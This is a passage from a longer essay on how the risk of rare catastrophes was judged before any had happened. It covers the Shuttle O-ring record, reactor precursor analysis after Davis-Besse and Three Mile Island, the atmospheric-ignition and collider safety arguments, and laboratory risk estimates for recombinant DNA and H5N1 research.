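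Even that was too optimistic for the early flights. NASA's safety office in Houston later calculated the risk at each stage of the programme. collectSPACE gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the Challenger accident. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how the office applied the latest risk model and everything NASA had learned in 30 years to milestones from the first flight onwards.

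These figures imply that NASA should have expected to lose two or three of its first 25 flights. It lost one, which is compatible with the calculation because there was a 25% chance of losing one or none. If the calculation is right, NASA had only a 7% chance of reaching the 25th flight without a loss, and the managers treated luck as proof that the Shuttle was safe.

### How damage became a safety margin

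Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster rocket. The design called for no damage to the rings from hot gas, but on several flights gas burned away part of a ring or leaked past one. When officials reviewed whether Challenger was safe to fly, they noted that gas had eroded a ring on an earlier flight to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so the officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

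Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through when the first traffic crosses, the design has failed, because the expected load should not have damaged it at all. The remaining two-thirds of the beam are not a safety factor. The O-ring damage also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood. NASA had a formula for predicting it, but some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half, so there was no good reason to expect the damage on the next flight to stay within a third of the radius.

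The record did contain a clue to the cause. The commission compared all the earlier flights and found O-ring damage on all four that had launched with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the twenty with joints at 66°F or warmer. Challenger's launch was much colder than any before it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it. But the discussion of temperature compared only the flights with damage. Those flights had launched in both cool and warm weather, so the pattern was hard to see without the undamaged flights.

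In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to this point the "normalization of deviance". By her account, it did not require anyone to break a rule. When engineers found damage they had not predicted, they studied it, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and widened the range they considered acceptable. Similar damage on the next flight then fell within that range, and the Shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm their reasoning. Both engineers and managers took part. NASA made this mistake over years and documented each step, while people in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments made a similar one in a few minutes.

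Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failure. After inspectors found cracks in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. This dropped the factor of two and let the blades run for as long as the cracked ones had. Some officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman granted that this might be acceptable if cracks always grew slowly, but asked how well anyone knew that they did.

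Feynman saw standards slipping elsewhere at NASA, but not in the flight software group. A separate team tested each new program as a suspicious customer would, and the programmers investigated the origin of every error it found. The team had found only about six errors in all, and managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they found so few.

### A core-melt frequency from pumps and valves

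The people who first estimated the risk of a reactor accident had no accidents to count. By the late 1970s, the largest American power reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a risk of one melt per 100 reactor-years. But reactors contain thousands of pumps, valves and switches, which fail often enough to count. A study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen therefore tried to calculate the frequency of a core melt from the failures of these parts. Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety official, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

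The analysts began with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. For each system they drew a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the core, each independently fails one time in 100, and both draw water through one valve that fails one time in 1,000. The whole system then fails about 0.11% of the time, mostly because of the shared valve, as with the dam's two motors and their fuse box. If the system is needed once in ten years and a backup fails one time in 100, the core melts by this path about once in 900,000 years. The analysts added up the frequencies of all the paths they thought mattered.

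The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. The commission, which regulates American reactors, announced that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

After complaints from Congress, the commission asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure it had greatly understated their uncertainty.

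Lewis and colleagues were particularly annoyed by how the study estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail to go in. One rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, they all fail one time in a million. The study multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been hundreds of times higher.

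They also criticised the study for extending its results from two reactors to about a hundred without allowing for differences between them. But they thought it was too pessimistic about operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as a crew had done when fire damaged control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, but agreed that its error ranges were far too narrow.

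Two of the panel's remarks became important within months. The panel complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect the study's finding that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk. Some members also had "a nagging uncertainty" about whether the study had missed an important path to a core melt. They thought precursors of any such path should already have begun to appear in operating records but had gone unrecognised, with the possible exception of the Browns Ferry fire. They recommended analysing precursors as they appeared.

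The commission accepted the findings. In January 1979, its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks later.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A precursor had occurred a year before the panel reported. On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off part of the water supply that carried heat away from the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should have. The valve then opened and closed nine times before sticking open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Precursor Description and Data* sheet records that a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit.

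Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators stopped them. They had been watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank at the top of the cooling system whose level normally shows how full the system is. With the valve above it stuck open, steam formed elsewhere and pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. After about twenty minutes, the operators realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

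Almost the same thing happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor also designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Kemeny (1979), who chaired the President's Commission on the accident, called the initial fault unimportant in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. The commission found that a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the relief valve had been sent, not that the valve had closed.

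| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the start | 9% | Full |
| Fuel | Almost new | Well into its cycle |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Emergency pumps | Crew cut back the flow | Crew cut back the flow |
| Time taken to stop the leak | 20 to 25 minutes | 138 minutes |
| Outcome | Minor damage | Severe core damage |

Used fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. The fuel at Davis-Besse had run for the equivalent of only one day at full power, so it gave off less heat, and the crew had much more time to find the leak than the crew at Three Mile Island. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His own crew had stopped the pumps for the same reason.

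Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognised the danger soon after the first event, and Joseph Kelly raised it in November 1977. In February 1978, Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, told its licensing manager that operators must keep the emergency pumps running at full flow until the pumps could make up for the reactor's heat (Dunn, 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*). Dunn warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Another department worried that the proposed instruction could fill the cooling system completely and damage it. More than a year later, the company had still not answered the question, and no new instruction had reached Three Mile Island.

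Dunn wrote his memo seven months before Lewis and colleagues wrote that precursors had escaped recognition. His evidence was stronger than any count of reactor-years, because he had watched the first steps of an accident and could explain what would come next. But his warning did not reach the operators who needed it or the panel that was looking for such evidence.

In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises the regulator, sent Congress a calculation of what the 1975 study's methods could have predicted. Directly applying its event trees gave meaningless results. The study had analysed a reactor by another maker, Westinghouse, and its trees did not include the possibility that a routine loss of feedwater would open the relief valve. Three of the committee's research fellows therefore drew a new tree for the Babcock & Wilcox design and multiplied five figures:

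- three losses of feedwater a year;
- a 50% chance that the plant had not blocked off its relief valve;
- a 3% chance that the valve would stick open;
- a 2.7% chance that the operators would stop the pumps;
- a 12.5% chance that they would fail to close off the leak in time.

The result is one such accident about every 6,600 years at each reactor. The fellows noted that anyone could have done this calculation before the accident.

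The 2.7% is doubtful because it treats the operators' mistakes as independent. The fellows gave each operator a 30% chance of making the mistake, assumed that three operators would have to make it, and multiplied the three chances together. But operators who share the same training and look at the same gauge are likely to make the same mistake. If every crew would have stopped the pumps, as the two crews in the table did, the chance is close to 100% and the estimate rises to about one accident in 180 reactor-years. The committee also relayed a calculation by Électricité de France, which gave about one in three million if the events were independent and one in 170 if operator errors linked them.

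### Turning an incident into a probability

The regulator had ordered a study of precursors shortly after the accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports of incidents at American reactors between 1969 and 1979. They examined 529 in detail and selected 169 as precursors.

For each incident, the analyst treats the failures that happened as certain, then calculates the chance that every remaining safeguard against core damage would also have failed. In the Davis-Besse event, the loss of feedwater, the stuck valve and the stopped pumps each get a probability of 1, so the analyst only has to estimate the chance that the crew would not have closed off the leak in time. With cool fuel, the crew had half an hour, and the committee's fellows estimated a 10% chance that each of three operators would miss the leak,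 or a 0.1% chance that all three would. At full power, the crew would have had only about fifteen minutes, and the estimate rose to 50% for each operator, which gives a 12.5% chance of core damage.

The method also works when the only event is that a safety system was out of order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump that was broken for six months at a plant that loses feedwater three times a year. On average, the plant would need the pump 1.5 times in that period. If the backup pump fails one time in 100, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in ten, the conditional chance of core damage is 1.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.15%. Minarick and Kukielka treated precursors of 0.1% or more as significant, and found 52 of them.

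To estimate the rate of core damage, the analyst adds up the precursors' conditional chances of core damage and divides by the number of reactor-years. If a fleet runs for 400 reactor-years and has three precursors, with chances of 12.5%, 1% and 0.1%, the total is 0.136 and the estimate is one accident in about 2,900 reactor-years. Without the precursors, the analyst could conclude from 400 reactor-years with no core damage only that the rate is probably below one in 133. If one more incident leads to core damage, it counts as 1, and the estimate rises to one in about 350.

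Minarick and Kukielka estimated the frequency of severe core damage from 1969 to 1979 at 1.7 to 4.5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. The other major contributors were the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where the operators lost many of their instruments.

Before 1986, a similar calculation could have cast doubt on Shuttle managers' estimate that the risk of losing a flight was 1 in 100,000. Seven of the 24 earlier flights had damaged O-rings. If each damaged ring had even a 5% chance of failing completely, the risk was about one loss in 70 flights. For the managers' estimate to be right, a damaged ring would have needed less than a 1 in 29,000 chance of failing, and nobody at NASA had evidence for that.

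### How well did the estimates do?

The first precursor estimate was controversial because it was much higher than earlier ones. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced it, wrote in the preface that it might be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high. The estimate also described reactors that had since changed. Novak told a licensing appeal board in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)* that the estimate was not the regulator's position and that required modifications should remove about 85% of the risk. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* found signs of a lower rate in 1980 and 1981.

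In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. By then, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Five had suffered severe core damage, three at Fukushima and one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This count leaves out smaller fuel-melting accidents at early plants.

| Estimate | One damaged core per |
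|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Minarick and Kukielka, for 1969 to 1979 | 220 to 590 reactor-years |
| The same, less Novak's 85% | 1,500 to 3,900 reactor-years |
| Worldwide count to 2011 | 2,900 reactor-years |

By this count, the 1975 figure was about seven times too optimistic, though it covered only one country's reactors and only complete melting. The close match between the last two rows is partly luck, since Novak's figure had nothing to do with Soviet reactors or Japanese tsunamis. Fukushima damaged three cores in one accident, so counting accidents instead of reactors lowers the rate to one in 4,800.

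American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without severe core damage. If even the lower end of the first precursor estimate were right, we would expect about seven cases in that time, and the probability of having none would be roughly one in 900. Either American reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island or the estimate was too high, and probably both.

### Accidents without a known path

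Precursor analysis depends on honest reporting. A plant that records every fault can look more dangerous than one that doesn't, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought that differences in reporting explained some of the variation in failure rates between plants. Most of the incidents that analysts call precursors are not followed by an accident, so a precursor is not proof that disaster is near. Analysts weigh each incident by the conditional probability that it would lead to an accident, but that estimate often relies on someone's judgement of how operators would behave.

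The most serious limitation is that the analyst must already know a path from the incident to the accident. Dunn could predict what would follow from stopping the pumps because he knew how water and steam behave in a reactor. Someone using only the 1975 event trees would have placed the Davis-Besse event on a branch that did not end in a core melt, and might have classified it as a harmless fault. Anyone who wanted to treat AI incidents as precursors of a catastrophe would also need to know a path from one to the other.

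Knowing how an accident would unfold isn't enough if nobody expects the event that starts it. Engineers had long known that a reactor that loses all electrical power can lose its cooling, as happened at Fukushima. But the plant's operating records covered only about forty years and included no wave large enough to flood the backup generators.

At Davis-Besse, inspectors found in 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The staff had known that the nozzles in the lid would eventually crack and leak. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they expected the problem to appear at other plants first because theirs was relatively new. The regulator replied that the probability of an unacceptable event is always low, and that the company had behaved as if this one "can't happen".

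## How were feared laboratory disasters judged before any had occurred?

Reactor engineers who had never seen a core melt could still use records of pump and valve failures to estimate the risk. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no comparable records when one of them asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere, so they had to answer from theory. Particle physicists did the same decades later, when people feared that a collider could destroy the Earth. Biologists who worried about dangerous new microbes had more evidence, because laboratory workers had long handled microbes and occasionally been infected by them.

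### Would the air burn?

In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If the energy released by fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took his worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Emil Konopinski then worked through the problem, and in 1991 Bethe recalled that Konopinski's papers had settled it.

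Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test. They reasoned that the reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Collisions between nitrogen nuclei produce the energy, which is lost mainly when hot electrons give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent to it.

Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every collision at high energy caused a reaction and that each reaction released as much usable energy as it plausibly could. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

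Although an engineer would consider 1.6 a thin margin even for a bridge, the real margin was larger, because the calculation already included the exaggerated assumptions and no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. By the physicists' figures, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The first bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more energy. According to the report's summary, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, this effect "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

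The three physicists were more cautious on the last page, where they left open a distant possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They thought the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work highly desirable.

The often-repeated risk figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance. The 1946 report gives no probability, only a safety factor of 1.6, which is a ratio of energies with no obvious conversion into odds. Someone could have estimated the odds that the argument was wrong, but that would have been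 a judgement about the physicists' reliability rather than the behaviour of nitrogen.

The first test did provide some evidence. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on a longer extrapolation from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the remaining risk look small. Over the next few years, physicists also learned how hard it is to start a large fusion reaction on purpose, even with carefully chosen fuel, which was further evidence that a bomb would not start one by accident in ordinary air.

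In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take for a nuclear bomb to detonate the oceans. They found that seawater would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and that the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons. This answer is more reassuring than a bare "impossible" because readers can see how large an error would have to be to matter.

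### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out an atmospheric fire, tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a bad model built on a good theory. The designers understood nuclear reactions well, but assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing. It supplied much of the unexpected energy.

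The United States had set off more than forty nuclear explosions before Bravo, so the designers had plenty of experience. But Bravo was the country's first test of a hydrogen bomb with this kind of solid fuel. The designers' record of good predictions came from other designs, just as the dam keeper's twenty years of experience came from the old wall.

At Bravo, the same institution was wrong by a factor of two or more about a fusion reaction in an experiment it knew to be dangerous. That error is larger than the atmosphere calculation's safety margin of 1.6, but the two calculations had different purposes. The bomb designers wanted the most accurate figure, so an omission could throw them off in either direction. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit. They had already counted every energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction, so one they had overlooked could hardly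 have made matters worse. They had also checked the hydrogen in steam, in case an explosion raised clouds of it from the sea. Bravo therefore gives little reason to doubt their estimate of nitrogen's energy output, but more reason to doubt that they had thought of every way for the air to burn, a question they had left open.

### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

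P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument. In their example, the argument looks very solid, so they give it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also think the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument fails, and put that at one in 1,000 too. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Making the report's figure smaller doesn't help:

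| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's new collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper adds that physicists have never published odds. A number that small can be a correct result within a theory, but nobody can be that sure the theory is right.

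Ord and colleagues collected rough evidence on how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in one medical database retracted about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

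Most of those errors were harmless, which matters for the other unknown, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails. A copying mistake in a proof that the Moon will not fall is no reason to expect it to fall. If an argument fails, our estimate of the risk should return to roughly what it would have been without the argument. An argument with a one in 1,000 chance of failing can therefore lower our estimate by a factor of about 1,000 at most, however small the probability it gives. A risk we would otherwise have put at one in 1,000 can fall to one in a million, and a risk we would have put at one in a billion, because nothing known to physics suggests it, can fall to one in a trillion.

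A second argument can lower the estimated risk further if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each fail one time in 1,000 both fail one time in a million, which lowers the estimate in the example to about one in a billion. But if both rely on a theory that has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the estimate can't fall below one in ten million. The shared theory is a common point of failure, like the single fuse box that served both of the dam's motors.

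Some critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues replied that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

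### Cosmic rays as an operating record

In the late 1990s, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to collide heavy nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that a collision would create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable, negatively charged and able to react with ordinary matter, one could grow inside the Earth and convert the whole planet into strange matter. Another fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, and that the change would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive.

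Nobody had run such a collider, but cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than a collider can reach. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this record in 1983 to argue that accelerators would not destabilise empty space. Suppose the Earth has received as many comparable collisions as 100,000 colliders would produce in their working lives. By the rule of three, its survival implies a risk of at most about one in 33,000 per collider. Other planets and stars have received vastly more collisions, and including them lowers the limit much further.

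The record of cosmic-ray collisions is useful only if they resemble the artificial ones. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary atom, the debris flies on at great speed and might pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave debris that barely moves. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked in 1999 at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets these collisions made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic field, end up inside newly forming stars, and destroy them in explosions that astronomers would count as supernovae. The number of supernovae astronomers see limits the risk from the Brookhaven collider to less than two in a billion for each year it ran.

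Ord and colleagues counted about thirty steps in this argument. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, over a million times the limit it was meant to establish. Adrian Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) described hypothetical properties of strangelets for which the astronomical limits would not apply. Kent added that these gaps did not affect the theoretical case, which gave physicists other reasons to doubt that negatively charged strangelets exist, or that the collider could make them if they did.

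Kent's better-known criticism, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), was about how small the risk had to be to be acceptable. Dar and his co-authors, and at first Brookhaven's review panel, suggested that the astronomical evidence was reassuring on its own. But with six billion people alive, a risk of two in a billion a year would mean an average of twelve deaths a year, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill twelve bystanders a year. Kent calculated that, even without counting future generations, the risk should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to match established policy on radiation hazards, which is two million times lower.

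In defense of the early reviews, two in a billion was the largest risk the astronomical evidence allowed, not an estimate of the actual risk. The physicists thought the real risk was far lower because of their theories, so the reassurance came from theory rather than the cosmic record. Kent's standard also creates a difficulty that neither side could remove. An argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed can support a risk limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the risk would be below one in a trillion without that argument. Kent thought society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone builds the machine, and that people with no stake in the experiment should help check whether the experiment meets them.

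In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a different gap in the safety argument. It had ignored the anthropic shadow, which arises because a destroyed Earth would have no observers, so we could only find ourselves on one that had survived. Other stars still provide evidence about strangelets, because their survival does not depend on ours, but not about a change in empty space that spreads at the speed of light, because we could not see it before it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck, and the Earth formed fairly late. This gave an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues call the original omission a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument.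 Someone who rejects the anthropic shadow, as Thomas does, may think the flaw is less serious, but the experts' disagreement about what the evidence means is itself a reason not to trust a very small risk estimate.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised a new worry about microscopic black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each needed only if the one before it fails. First, several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and damaged it long ago. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers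 still observe.

Ord and colleagues admired this design but still thought that the safety report should not settle the question. Suppose society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths in exchange for running the collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the total chance of disaster must then be below about one in 6.5 million. If the report has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given that flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no substantial argument for a figure that low. Most physicists would probably say it is far lower, because a mistake in the report would not bring dangerous black holes into existence. No experiment can settle this disagreement, which is over how far to rely on a general understanding of physics once a particular argument has failed.

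The collider has run since 2010, with long shutdowns. Sixteen years without disaster would, by themselves, be consistent with a risk as high as about 19% a year. This record is the weakest evidence available that the collider is safe, and the survival of white dwarfs is much stronger evidence.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they knew more. No one had been harmed, and they described the danger as only potential.

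About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and that a few experiments should wait. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conclusions into rules for the research it funded. The rules banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment. They also required many experiments to use weakened strains of bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

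Those levels were largely guesses, made mostly by molecular biologists, who knew how to move genes but not how epidemics start. In 1977 specialists in intestinal bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic germ by accident. A bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and this strain had lost several of them after decades in the laboratory. The specialists' experience was a good reason for less fear because it had taught them about the steps between an escape and an epidemic, which were the steps in dispute.

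Other evidence also suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. Biologists found in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene by chance would seldom be able to use it. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis argued that gut bacteria had been meeting DNA from dead animal cells for millions of years. That history served as a kind of operating record, much like the history of cosmic-ray collisions. NIH scientists tested the original fear directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Critics replied that one virus in one kind of bacterium was a narrow test.

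Meanwhile, hundreds of laboratories did the work with no known illnesses from it. The NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979 and exempted most experiments in the following years. The safety record alone could not rule out rare accidents. If 300 laboratories had worked for five years without harm, then by the rule of three the rate could still have been as high as one harmful accident every 500 laboratory-years, or more than one every two years across the 300. For anything rarer than that, the NIH had to rely on what the experiments and the disease specialists had shown about mechanisms.

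The record also covered only experiments that the rules allowed, done with the required precautions, so it could not show that the forbidden experiments were safe or that the precautions had been unnecessary. The NIH loosened the rules in steps, starting with the experiments it understood best, so that each step could add to the evidence for the next.

### Two estimates for one laboratory

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin showed that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and more than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. In January 2012, thirty-nine researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014, the American government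 stopped new funding for such work while it considered the risks.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. American laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous agents had reported four infections of staff in high-containment units over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. In various models, the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu would spread out of control ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year it does the work. Records from a government institute that logged hours of work gave a chance of 0.05% to 0.6% a year for each full-time worker.

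They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Their article estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Two months later, *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected this to between 20 million and 1.6 billion, or an average of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. The original low figure was ten times too small, even though Lipsitch and Inglesby were careful and knew that opponents would check every line. This is the sort of error that Ord and colleagues had in mind.

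According to *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015), Fouchier told a symposium in December 2014 that he preferred no numbers to "ridiculous numbers that make no sense". A month later he published his own estimates in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He started from the same American records, but noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He then lowered the estimated risk in several steps to account for the safeguards in Rotterdam, where staff handle the virus inside airtight cabinets. He concluded that an infection would occur among the ten people with access less than once in a million years, and would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

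The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier's steps account for all of it:

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction |
|---|---|
| No viral infections in the records, counted per worker | 14-fold |
| Better equipment, training and procedures | 10-fold |
| Vaccinated staff | 3-fold |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5-fold |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100-fold |
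| Quarantine after any exposure | 100-fold |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold |

Each of these reasons has some merit. A laboratory with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff is probably safer than an average one, but the American records don't show how much safer. Multiplying the seven reductions together justifies a factor of 40 million only if each is about right and still applies in full when the others have failed.

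### The replies

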